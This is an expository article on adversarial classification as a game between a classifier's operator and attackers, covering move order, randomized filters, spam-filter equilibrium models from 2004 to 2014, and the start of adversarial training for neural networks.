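# Classifiers against attackers as a game: who moves first, who moves second, and what randomness and secrecy change

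## The two players, what each can do, and why the order matters

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. An email provider uses one to separate spam from legitimate mail, and a bank uses one to flag card payments that look like fraud. In both cases, some of the people who supply the inputs want the program to give the wrong answer, and they adjust what they send until it does. Researchers call the study of this problem adversarial classification. Much of its theory comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

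The defender is the person or organisation that runs the classifier and wants correct labels. The attacker supplies some or all of the inputs and gains when the classifier mislabels them. The defender must also label honest inputs correctly, and the attacker must keep the altered input useful. A spammer, for example, gains nothing by getting an advertisement past the filter if the rewriting has removed the offer. Models of the game usually represent the attacker's limit as a single number, the perturbation budget ε (epsilon), which is the largest distance the attacker may move an input. For an image, that distance might be the largest change to any one pixel. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has altered, within the budget, so that the classifier mislabels it.

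### Adversarial risk

To say how well a classifier holds up, one needs a measure that takes the attacker into account. Let x be an input, y its correct label, θ the classifier, and l a loss that equals 1 when the classifier errs and 0 when it does not. The standard risk is the expected loss on untouched inputs. The adversarial risk, in the notation of Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, puts a worst case inside that expectation:

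$$R^{\varepsilon}_{adv}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\sup_{x'\,:\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} l(\theta,(x',y))\right]$$

For each input, the inner part of the formula is the highest loss at any point x' within distance ε. (The symbol sup means the maximum, or the least upper bound when no point attains it.) The outer part averages these losses over all inputs. When the budget ε is zero, the adversarial risk equals the standard risk.

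An example from Meunier and colleagues shows how far apart standard and adversarial risk can be. Inputs lie on a line. Half sit at 0 and have the label −1; a quarter sit at −1 and a quarter at +1, all with the label +1. One of their classifiers answers +1 to everything left of −1/2 and −1 to everything right of it. It errs only on the inputs at +1, so its standard risk is 1/4. An attacker with a budget of 1 can move the inputs at 0 to −1, where the classifier answers +1, and the inputs at −1 to 0, where it answers −1. The inputs at +1 were already misclassified, so every input is now misclassified and the adversarial risk is 1.

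The supremum in the formula is taken with θ fixed. The attacker knows the classifier and searches for its weak points, and the classifier does not change in response. So anyone who reports an adversarial risk has assumed that the classifier moves first and the attacker second.

### Strategies and solutions

A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices. For the defender, a pure strategy is one particular classifier. A mixed strategy is a randomized classifier, which draws its answer, or the model that produces the answer, at random for each query. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomized classifier as a map from each input to a probability distribution over labels, so a deterministic classifier is the special case where one label has all the probability. With a randomized classifier,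 the same altered input may get the right label on one draw and the wrong label on another, so *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) measures an attacker's success rate instead of defining a fixed set of adversarial examples.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. The supremum in the adversarial risk is the attacker's best response, chosen separately for each input. A game is zero-sum when one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

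In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the follower) sees the commitment and responds. In the standard example, from economics, one of two competing firms sets its production quantity before the other does. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the model applies only if the leader cannot go back on the commitment and the follower sees it before moving.

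### Two filters

Suppose a spammer can send two types of message and the defender has two filters. Filter A stops only type 1, and filter B stops only type 2. The defender can run only one filter at a time and loses 1 whenever a message gets through.

| Defender's loss | Attacker sends type 1 | Attacker sends type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender runs filter A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender runs filter B | 1 | 0 |

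If the defender visibly commits to one filter, it always loses, because the spammer looks up which filter is running and sends the type it misses. If the spammer commits first, say by printing a million copies of a type 1 message, the defender installs filter A and never loses. The table is the same in both cases, so the defender's loss falls from 1 to 0 only because the order of moves changes.

No pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium here, because in each of the four cells one player would rather switch. That player is the spammer in the cells with a 0 and the defender in the cells with a 1.

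Now suppose the defender chooses a filter for each message by flipping a fair coin and keeps the result hidden. A type 1 message gets through when the coin picks filter B, and a type 2 message gets through when it picks filter A, so each type gets through half the time. The spammer cannot do better than 1/2, even knowing that the coin is fair. Other odds are worse for the defender. If filter A runs with probability p, type 1 gets through with probability 1 − p and type 2 with probability p. The spammer picks the type with the larger probability, and that larger probability is smallest at p = 1/2. The answer is the same if the spammer must commit to a mixture and the defender can reply. The spammer then does best by mixing the types equally, and half the messages get through whichever filter runs. These two equal mixtures form the game's Nash equilibrium.

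In *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025) write such a table as a matrix G, the defender's probabilities over rows as x, and the attacker's probabilities over columns as y, so the expected loss is xᵀGy. They call a strategy with the best possible worst case a security strategy, and each fair coin above is one.

### What it costs to go first

Write L(d, a) for the defender's loss when the defender plays d and the attacker plays a. For any zero-sum game,

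$$\max_a \min_d L(d,a) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a L(d,a)$$

The attacker commits first on the left side of the inequality and the defender commits first on the right, so the defender never does worse by moving second. To prove this, take any defender's choice d′ and any attacker's choice a′. The defender's best reply to a′ gives the defender a loss of at most L(d′, a′), and the attacker's best reply to d′ gives the defender a loss of at least L(d′, a′). Since this is true of every pair, the largest loss the attacker can force by moving first cannot exceed the smallest loss the defender can guarantee by moving first. The difference between the two sides is the duality gap. With two filters and pure strategies, it is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible value.

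John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, the gap between moving first and moving second disappears once both players may use mixed strategies. This is the minimax theorem, and the expected payoff under optimal play, now the same in either order, is called the value of the game. For the filters it is 1/2. According to the survey chapter *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the mathematician Émile Borel had earlier suspected that some games might have no value even with mixed strategies.

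Conitzer points out that in two-player zero-sum games, the best mixed strategies to commit to are exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies, so a defender who plays one loses nothing by announcing its probabilities. The player who moves second does not need to randomize, because the loss from a mixed reply is an average of the losses from pure replies, and at least one of those is as good as the average. Meunier and colleagues note that, against any fixed randomized classifier, the attacker therefore has a best response that sends each input to one definite point.

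The theorem assumes that each player has finitely many strategies and can mix them, and classifiers may not meet these conditions. With infinitely many strategies, a zero-sum game can lack a value even when both sides mix; Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed one in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. A neural network has a continuum of possible settings, so the finite theorem does not apply directly, although Meunier and colleagues extend the equality to infinitely many classifiers under conditions on the loss. The equality can also fail when players do not mix. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), the players are two components of a learning system, each choosing one setting of its parameters, and the equality usually fails in the cases the book covers. The book therefore uses the Stackelberg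 equilibrium, in which it matters which component leads.

Going first can also be an advantage when the players' interests are only partly opposed. In Conitzer's example, a row player chooses Up or Down and a column player chooses Left or Right, with these payoffs (row player's first): Up-Left 1, 1; Up-Right 3, 0; Down-Left 0, 0; Down-Right 2, 1. When both move at once, Up is better for the row player whatever the column player does, so the column player chooses Left and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down first, the column player chooses Right and she gets 2. If she commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, Right is still his better choice, and her expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

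Real attackers often have costs and aims of their own, so the zero-sum assumption is a pessimistic modelling choice, though it sometimes does little harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) studies a finite game between a classifier and an attacker whose payoffs are not exact opposites, and shows that the players' best responses match those of a zero-sum game. The defender's expected payoff is therefore the same in every equilibrium, though the attacker's can vary.

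### Three senses of order

So far "first" has meant committing to a strategy first. The word has two other uses in the literature on classifiers, and switching between these meanings leads to mistakes in arguments about defenses. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists moving first and controlling what the others observe as separate ways for one party to change a game, and the same distinction matters here.

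The order of policies depends on who fixes a general rule that the other side can then study and adapt to. For a deployed classifier, the defender normally goes first. An email provider installs a filter and leaves it running for weeks, during which spammers can test messages against it. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives the same reason for treating the defender as the leader in security games, which are used to model problems such as scheduling patrols. The attacker can watch repeatedly and learn how often the defender takes each action. If the attacker could not watch, he adds, Nash equilibrium would arguably be the more natural concept.

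For a single input, the attacker acts first, because the message must arrive before the filter can label it. The order of actions can differ from the order in which the players commit to their policies. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) describes a variant game in which the leader reveals its policy, a probability distribution over actions, and then both players act simultaneously. The follower therefore knows the probability of each action but can't see which one the leader takes before choosing its own.

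Randomizing helps the defender only if the attacker can't see the result of the draw before responding. In the filter game the defender reached 1/2 because the coin flip stayed hidden. Now suppose the defender flips the coin once and installs the winning filter permanently, and the spammer can tell whether a message got through. The spammer sends a message of type 1. It gets through half the time, and either way the spammer learns which filter is running and can send the right type from then on. Out of 100 messages, an average of 99.5 arrive, compared with 50 if the defender flips the same coin again for each message. Conitzer makes the general point that committing to a distribution differs from randomly choosing which pure strategy to commit to. In the second case the follower sees the outcome before responding, so the leader might as well have picked the best pure strategy.

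The adversarial risk of a randomized classifier has this built in. If μ is the distribution from which the defender draws θ, Meunier and colleagues define

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{adv}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\sup_{x'\,:\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[l(\theta,(x',y))\big]\right]$$

The attacker chooses x′ knowing μ, but before θ is drawn. Exchanging the supremum and the inner expectation gives the risk against an attacker who sees θ before choosing. This risk is the average of the individual classifiers' adversarial risks, and an average is never lower than its lowest member, so randomizing can't do better than using the best single classifier.

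The usual strong opponent in this field, the white-box attacker, knows everything about the model and the defense except fresh random draws. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses the term "oblivious adversary" for someone who knows the original classifier and the code of the algorithm that hardens it, but not the algorithm's random bits. To prove that the hardened classifier resists this adversary, it is enough to control the classifier's behaviour at each fixed pair of nearby points, because the adversary can test only one point at a time. An attacker who had the random bits could search the whole neighbourhood for a point that the resulting classifier gets wrong.

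A defender therefore usually moves second in action but first in policy. The filter labels each message after it arrives, but the defender decided beforehand how the filter would treat every possible message, and the attacker writes the message knowing that rule. Replying last helps only if it makes better rules available. In the two-filter game, a defender who could recognise the type on arrival would run A against type 1 and B against type 2 and lose nothing, but that amounts to having a third filter that stops both types, which the game assumes the defender lacks. The same reasoning applies to a defender who adjusts the model after seeing each input. The adjustment procedure is itself a rule, and an attacker who learns it can plan around the adjustments before sending anything.

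## Spam filters and spammers: the first games, 2004 to 2014

In the early 2000s the standard spam filter was naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up the evidence from each word in a message, based on how often that word occurred in past spam and in past legitimate mail. It worked well until spammers began padding their messages with harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers rebuilt the filters by hand, and the spammers changed their tricks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) aimed to replace some of that manual work with a calculation. If a provider knows what a disguise costs the spammer and what a delivered message earns, it can work out which disguise the spammer will choose and correct the filter for it.

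### Prices instead of a budget

Dalvi and colleagues gave each player a table of gains and a list of prices. Write + for spam and − for legitimate mail. The provider gains U_C(ŷ, y) by giving the label ŷ to a message whose true label is y, and pays V_i to measure feature i of the message. For email a feature is usually the presence of a word, and measuring it costs almost nothing. The spammer gains U_A(ŷ, y) and pays W_i to change feature i, so that turning message x into x′ costs W(x, x′), the sum of the separate changes. If C is the filter and A is the spammer's rule for rewriting messages, the players maximise these two quantities:

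$$\text{provider:}\quad \sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\Big[U_C\big(C(A(x)),y\big)-\sum_{i\ \text{measured}} V_i\Big]$$

$$\text{spammer:}\quad \sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\Big[U_A\big(C(A(x)),y\big)-W\big(x,A(x)\big)\Big]$$

This model has no perturbation budget ε, so the spammer may rewrite a message as much as they like, but they stop when the rewriting costs more than delivery brings in. The spammer cannot alter legitimate mail, so A leaves it unchanged.

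Dalvi and colleagues state that a Nash equilibrium always exists in a special case, where each change of one message into another either costs one unit or is impossible. They thought searching for one was hopeless in general, because n yes-or-no features give 2ⁿ possible messages and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible filters. An equilibrium strategy also gives no guidance against an opponent who plays badly. So they fixed a sequence of moves. The provider trains an ordinary filter on untouched mail, the spammer finds the best reply to that filter, and the provider finds the best reply to the spammer.

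### The cheapest disguise

A naive Bayes filter computes the log odds that a message is spam:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}$$

Each word contributes its own term to the sum, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message when the odds exceed a threshold that depends on the provider's gains and losses:

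$$\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}>\frac{U_C(-,-)-U_C(+,-)}{U_C(+,+)-U_C(-,+)}$$

In the experiments, the provider gained 1 for a correct label, lost 1 for missing a spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate one. With a penalty of 10, the filter blocks a message only if spam is more than 5.5 times as likely as legitimate mail. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is 500.5.

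A blocked message's gap is the difference between its log odds and the log of the threshold. Each change the spammer can make has a cost and lowers the log odds by a known amount, and the spammer looks for the set of changes that closes the gap at the lowest total cost. Suppose a message has a gap of 3, adding "syntax" lowers the log odds by 2, adding "phoneme" lowers them by 1.5, and each added word costs 1. Neither word is enough alone, so the spammer needs both, at a total cost of 2. The spammer adds them if getting through is worth more than 2, and otherwise sends the message unchanged.

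This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to whole numbers and built up the answer one feature at a time. The running time is proportional to the gap multiplied by the number of possible feature values.

### The corrected filter and its blind spot

The spammer's rewriting changes only one of the probabilities in the provider's calculation, namely how likely a given text is when the sender is a spammer. The corrected filter replaces P(x′|+) with

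$$P_A(x'\mid +)=\sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid +)$$

which adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that would end up as x′ after the spammer's rewriting. A text that passes the old filter becomes suspect if it is the cheapest disguise for a lot of spam. Going through every possible original would take too long, so Dalvi and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the sum. The lower bound, which counts only the originals that differ from x′ in a single feature, worked well in practice.

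Both calculations assume complete information, meaning that each player knows the other's prices and gains, and the spammer knows the word probabilities inside the filter. The spammer plans against plain naive Bayes and does not expect the provider to react. The provider expects the spammer to carry out that plan and assumes that nobody tampered with the training mail. Neither considers what the spammer will do once the corrected filter is running.

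If the old filter would block a spam message that the spammer would find worth disguising, a spammer who follows the plan never sends it undisguised. The formula therefore gives the original text a corrected probability P_A of zero, and the corrected filter lets it through. Any spammer who noticed this could go back to sending the original text.

### What the spam experiments measured

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two email collections. Ling-Spam holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The other collection has 642 legitimate messages and 789 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units of utility for each spam message delivered and lost some for each change made to a message. In the first scenario, the spammer could add words and lost 1 unit per word. In the second, the spammer could also add words but lost 0.1 units per character.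 In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and lost 1 unit per replacement. The table gives the errors on Ling-Spam for the smallest and largest penalties on blocking legitimate mail.

| Mail and filter | Spam missed (penalty 10) | Legitimate mail blocked (penalty 10) | Spam missed (penalty 1,000) | Legitimate mail blocked (penalty 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
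| Untouched mail, naive Bayes | 94 | 2 | 165 | 1 |
| Words added, naive Bayes | 481 | 2 | 481 | 1 |
| Words added, corrected filter | 93 | 0 | 164 | 0 |
| Words priced by length, naive Bayes | 477 | 2 | 477 | 1 |
| Words priced by length, corrected filter | 94 | 0 | 165 | 0 |
| Synonyms, naive Bayes | 408 | 2 | 414 | 1 |
| Synonyms, corrected filter | 164 | 1 | 229 | 0 |

Adding up to 20 words got each of the 481 spam messages past naive Bayes. The corrected filter missed 93, one fewer than naive Bayes missed without an attack. It also stopped blocking legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues explain that the filter now clears a legitimate message that looks like undisguised spam, because a spammer was unlikely to have sent it in that form. This matters when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 1,000, because one such error lowers the provider's total by 1,001, while missing all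 481 spam messages instead of catching them lowers it by 962.

These figures are for a provider who moves last, because the spammer in the experiment targets a filter that the provider has already replaced. The table does not include the corrected filter's adversarial risk against a spammer who studies the correction and responds to it.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the game over repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and found the smallest disguise that would fool it, and the provider then corrected for that disguise. The corrected filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the players never reached an equilibrium, and the provider's utility swung between two values. The spammer could only add words, and chose those most typical of legitimate mail. Once spam was full of these words, they no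 longer suggested legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. A round later they suggested legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to using them. The two filters in the previous section's table produce the same kind of cycle.

A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that it was unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the filter perfectly. They studied how much an attacker could find out, gave efficient procedures for reverse engineering linear classifiers well enough to attack them, and tried these procedures on spam data. Naive Bayes with word features is a linear classifier because it adds up one score per word, so a spammer who starts out knowing nothing about such a filter can still learn enough to attack it.

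### Senders who are only partly the enemy

Two papers from the University of Potsdam focused on how much the spammer knows when choosing a disguise. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the senders see the filter before they write. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012), both sides choose at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. The cost functions have the same form in both papers.

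Let x₁ to xₙ be past messages written as vectors of word features, with label y = +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The provider picks a vector of weights w and blocks a message when its score w·x is positive. The senders pick a rewritten version ẋ of each message. With the logistic loss ℓ(z, y) = log(1 + e^(−yz)), which is large when the score z has the wrong sign for the label y, the costs are

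$$J_P(w,\dot x)=\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\ell(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_P}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$J_S(w,\dot x)=\sum_{i=1}^n b_i\,\ell(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,-1)+\frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\dot x_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

The numbers a_i and b_i measure how much message i matters to the provider and to the senders, respectively, and each set sums to 1. The provider's second term penalizes large weights, which keeps the filter from fitting chance patterns in the training mail. The senders' second term penalizes rewriting, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the old message and the new one.

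The game is not zero-sum, mostly because of the −1 in the senders' loss. "The senders" are everyone who writes to the provider's customers, honest or not, and the −1 means they all want a low score. The provider wants a high score for spam, so the interests clash there, but it wants a low score for legitimate mail, where the two losses are identical. The penalties for large weights and for rewriting mail also each apply to only one side. Brückner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details. That aim conflicts with the provider's goal of catching nearly all spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail, but the two are not exact opposites. A provider who assumed they were would prepare for attacks that no sender has a reason to make.

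### When both sides choose at once

If neither side sees the other's choice, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. For a provider to rely on it, there should be only one. With two, the provider might play its part of one while the senders play their part of the other, and both could end up with arbitrarily high losses.

Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, the charges are strongly convex and smooth, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. It is the only one if three more conditions hold. The two players' losses must have the same curvature at every score. The logistic losses meet this, because ℓ(z, +1) and ℓ(z, −1) differ only by z, and a straight line has no curvature. The senders' price of rewriting one message must not depend on how they rewrite the others, unless both players weight the messages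 identically. And the two charges must be large enough in combination. For the logistic game it is sufficient that

$$\rho_P\,\rho_S\;\ge\; n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i b_i$$

When every message has weight 1/n, the right-hand side is 1. So the easier it is for senders to rewrite their mail, the more strongly the provider must penalize large filter weights. The proof collects the second derivatives of both cost functions in one matrix and shows that, under these conditions, the matrix is positive definite everywhere. Each player's penalty on its own moves then outweighs the effect of the opponent's moves, which rules out a second equilibrium.

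*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) contained an earlier version of the theorem with a faulty proof. The proof wrote the matrix as a sum of two matrices, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum, which does not follow. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at Würzburg, found the error and became a co-author of the repaired version.

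The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so experiments tested how far it can be violated. They ran two solution methods from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. All runs reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and also when the product of the charges was as low as a quarter of the required value. At an eighth or a sixteenth of that value, some runs failed to converge or reached different equilibria.

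### When the filter goes first

Real spammers can send test messages, so Brückner and Scheffer also solved the Stackelberg version, with the provider as leader. The provider then faces a two-level optimisation problem:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\dot x}\ J_P(w,\dot x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot x\in\arg\min_{x'}J_S(w,x')$$

The inner problem, in the constraint, gives the senders' best reply to w. In the outer problem, the provider chooses w, anticipating that reply. When the senders have several equally good replies, the provider takes the maximum over them to prepare for the one that is worst for it.

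Two-level problems are hard in general, NP-hard even when every function in them is linear. Here the inner problem has a convenient solution. Setting the derivative of J_S with respect to one rewritten message to zero gives

$$\dot x_i = x_i-\frac{n\,b_i}{\rho_S}\,\sigma(w\cdot\dot x_i)\,w,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

So the senders move each message in the direction opposite to the filter's weights, further when its score is high and less far when the penalty for rewriting is large. Substituting this expression into the provider's objective leaves a single optimisation problem with one extra equation per message, which standard software can solve, though perhaps only to a local optimum. The solution is an approximation because the derivation lets messages move anywhere in the feature space, while a real email either contains a word or does not.

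In a simpler variant, the senders' loss is just the score, so they shift every message by the same amount, which lowers its score by some κ regardless of its content. A provider who expects this trains the filter with a wider safety margin for spam, 1 + κ instead of 1, and a narrower one for legitimate mail, 1 − κ. Researchers already knew of a classifier with these uneven margins, and Brückner and Scheffer showed that it solves this game.

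### Which assumption the email supports

Brückner and colleagues measured how much an equilibrium filter gains or loses when senders behave as the theory predicts. They could not be certain that real spammers do, so they computed how senders would rewrite their messages at equilibrium and applied those changes to real messages. The table shows the filters' F-measures on mail from a commercial email provider, averaged over 100 repetitions. The F-measure combines the share of blocked messages that were spam with the share of spam that was blocked, and a perfect filter scores 1.

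| Filter | Senders do not adapt | Senders play the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Equilibrium filter | 0.924 | 0.925 |

The equilibrium filter loses 0.033 against senders who never change and gains 0.013 against senders who play the equilibrium. On three other collections, the loss was between 0.001 and 0.017 and the gain between 0.006 and 0.018. On the provider's mail, the equilibrium filter is therefore worth using only if adaptation is fairly common.

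The other test used real mail in the order it arrived. Each of the four collections held 75,000 to 170,000 messages, and the longest covered 1999 to 2006. Both papers trained each method 20 times on 400 of the oldest messages, divided the later mail in each collection into 20 consecutive periods, and counted the periods in which one method did significantly better than another. Across the four collections, this gave 80 comparisons per pair of methods.

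In the 2012 paper, the best method was the equilibrium version of the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. It beat the ordinary support vector machine in 65 periods and lost in 2. It won 57 and lost 3 against a worst-case filter, which was trained on the assumption that spammers delete whichever words hurt the provider most. These counts don't measure the margin of each win. The game-based filters did about as well as the others on a collection that covered only about three months, where old and new mail were nearly alike. Their lead also shrank as the training set grew, and one of the two solution methods took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

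The 2011 paper compared the two orders of moves over 80 periods. The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss beat the simultaneous-move filter in 16 periods and lost to it in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. Against ordinary logistic regression, the Stackelberg filter won in 57 periods and lost in 5, while the simultaneous-move filter won in 72 and lost in none. The assumption about senders' motives mattered much more than the order of moves. A Stackelberg filter built for senders whose only aim is to hurt the provider beat the other Stackelberg filter in 9 periods and lost to it in 48, and it beat the simultaneous-move filter in 2 and lost to it in 57.

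A score of 16 to 14 is weak evidence that the order of moves is unimportant. The people who wrote this email never saw any of the filters in the study. They were adapting to the filters they met at the time, so the data show spam drifting away from its older forms, but not senders responding to the particular w that the provider chose. Both models predict this drift. An experiment that could separate them would need senders who probe the actual filter, so these data can't test Brückner and Scheffer's argument about that situation. They point out that the simultaneous equilibrium protects the provider only if the senders are rational, the equilibrium is unique and the senders have learned nothing about the filter, while the Stackelberg solution requires only that the senders be rational.

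Both solutions also need a value for ρ_S, the penalty on senders for rewriting their mail, which the provider cannot look up. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from the most recent training mail, but its value made almost no difference there, although it did matter on later mail. They therefore fixed it at values that had worked well across many settings. The models matched experience in one respect without being designed to. In the logistic equilibrium on the provider's mail, the senders added about 22 words to each spam message and deleted 31, but changed fewer than two words in each legitimate one.

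### Choosing between two filters at random

All the filters described so far are deterministic. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked what a provider gains by training two filters and choosing between them at random for each message. They first extended Lowd and Meek's work on reverse engineering, showing that if the provider can train a filter efficiently, an attacker can copy it efficiently by collecting its decisions and training the same kind of model on them. A perfect copy exists within that family of models because the filter itself belongs to it.

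A provider can make its spam filter harder to copy by switching randomly between two filters. Let Δ be the share of messages on which the two filters disagree, and p the probability of using filter 1. The attacker's best guess is whichever filter the provider uses more often, and even with unlimited data that guess is wrong on a share Δ·min(p, 1 − p) of the decisions. In tests on the Enron email collection, Vorobeychik and Li trained the two filters on separate halves of the vocabulary and switched between them with equal probability. This made copying harder, but the effect shrank as the provider's training set grew, because two well-trained filters seldom disagree.

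They then considered a targeted attack, in which the attacker looks for one message that gets past a particular filter. If the provider happens to use that filter, the attack succeeds. If the provider uses the other one, it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. An attacker who goes after the filter with the higher probability q therefore succeeds with probability

$$q+(1-q)(1-\Delta)=1-(1-q)\Delta$$

This is lowest at q = 1/2, where it equals 1 − Δ/2. The two filters in the previous section disagree on every spam message, so Δ = 1 and the formula gives the same 1/2. Even odds are best no matter how accurate each filter is, because the attacker always picks a message that the targeted filter gets wrong.

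By the same formula, choosing at random between two filters helps little when both are accurate. Two filters that each err on 5 percent of messages can disagree on at most 10 percent, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 95 percent of the time. Less accurate filters can disagree more and would do better here, a conclusion that Vorobeychik and Li call surprising and do not recommend acting on. The calculation also assumes that the attacker targets one filter at a time. They concede that an attacker who knows the true labels and both families of models could look for a message that fools both filters, and would then succeed every time, however often each filter is used.

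For indiscriminate attacks the advice reverses. Suppose the attacker spoils a fixed share f of all decisions without choosing the messages, and the filters' ordinary error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, with filter 2 the better one. The provider's error is then

$$f+(1-f)\big(p\,\varepsilon_1+(1-p)\,\varepsilon_2\big)$$

The provider's odds affect only the mail that the attack has missed, and the better filter does better on that mail, so the provider should always use it (p = 0). Randomizing can still help if the better filter is clearly easier to attack and the attacker goes after whichever filter is used more, because even odds then draw the attack towards the filter that is harder to attack. Vorobeychik and Li expected this to be rare. They place most spam near the indiscriminate end and spear phishing, which uses messages written for particular victims, near the targeted end. On their account,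 randomizing therefore does little for ordinary spam filters, the case that started this literature.

### An attacker whose aims the defender does not know

In every model so far, the defender knows the attacker's costs and gains. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) relaxed this assumption in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*. They extended the finite game of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, in which the defender may choose any classifier. The attacker is now one of several types, and the defender knows only how probable each type is. An attacker of type i who sends input v gains Uᵢᵘ(v) if it goes undetected and loses Uᵢᵈ(v) if it is caught. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also loses from false alarms.

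The number of possible classifiers is astronomically large, but the payoffs depend only on π(v), the probability that the defender flags input v. An attacker of type i who sends v expects to gain

$$U_i^u(v)-\pi(v)\big(U_i^u(v)+U_i^d(v)\big)$$

To hold this type to a gain of at most G_i, the defender must flag every v with probability at least

$$\frac{U_i^u(v)-G_i}{U_i^u(v)+U_i^d(v)}$$

Flagging more often than that only adds false alarms. Suppose a bank faces one type of fraudster, who keeps the full amount of an undetected payment and loses 200 euros' worth of effort when caught. To cap the fraudster's expected gain at 100 euros, the bank flags a payment of 1,000 euros with probability 900/1,200, or 75 percent, and one of 300 euros with probability 200/500, or 40 percent. It never flags payments of 100 euros or less. With several types, the bank flags each payment with the highest probability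 required for any type. The policy then needs only one number per type, however many different payments are possible. To carry it out, the bank can draw a random threshold between 0 and 1 and flag every payment whose flagging probability π(v) is at least that high.

In this game the order of moves does not matter to the defender. The attacker cannot influence the cost of false alarms on honest customers, so adding that cost to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's behaviour. The defender's equilibrium policy is therefore minimax, and Roussillon and Loiseau note that it would also be minimax in a Stackelberg game. Brückner and Scheffer's game has no such equivalence, because the provider chooses a single filter and the senders' interests partly match its own.

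Because the policy has so few parameters, the defender can fit it to labelled examples without knowing the distribution of honest inputs, and the error bounds do not grow with the number of possible inputs. The defender can also learn the policy during use with low regret, meaning that its total loss over many rounds stays close to that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The defender still has to know the range of gains open to each type of attacker. Roussillon and Loiseau think this is easy to find in many applications, since it is only the most damage that a detected or an undetected attack can do.

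They restrict the theory to problems such as spam and fraud, where nobody would need a classifier if there were no attackers. Recognising objects in photographs is useful even without attackers, and an attacker there starts from an image that already has a correct label and tries to make the classifier label it wrongly.

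## Adversarial training: the defender commits and the worst attack answers

An attacker can make an ordinary neural network mislabel almost every picture by changing the pixels by amounts a person would not notice. The usual defense is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network while it is still learning and teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. Researchers had tried several versions of the idea before Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem:

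$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to a picture x with label y. S usually allows every pixel to change by at most ε. The formula has the same form as the adversarial risk, but its loss L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The cross-entropy changes smoothly with the weights, so a computer can reduce it in small steps.

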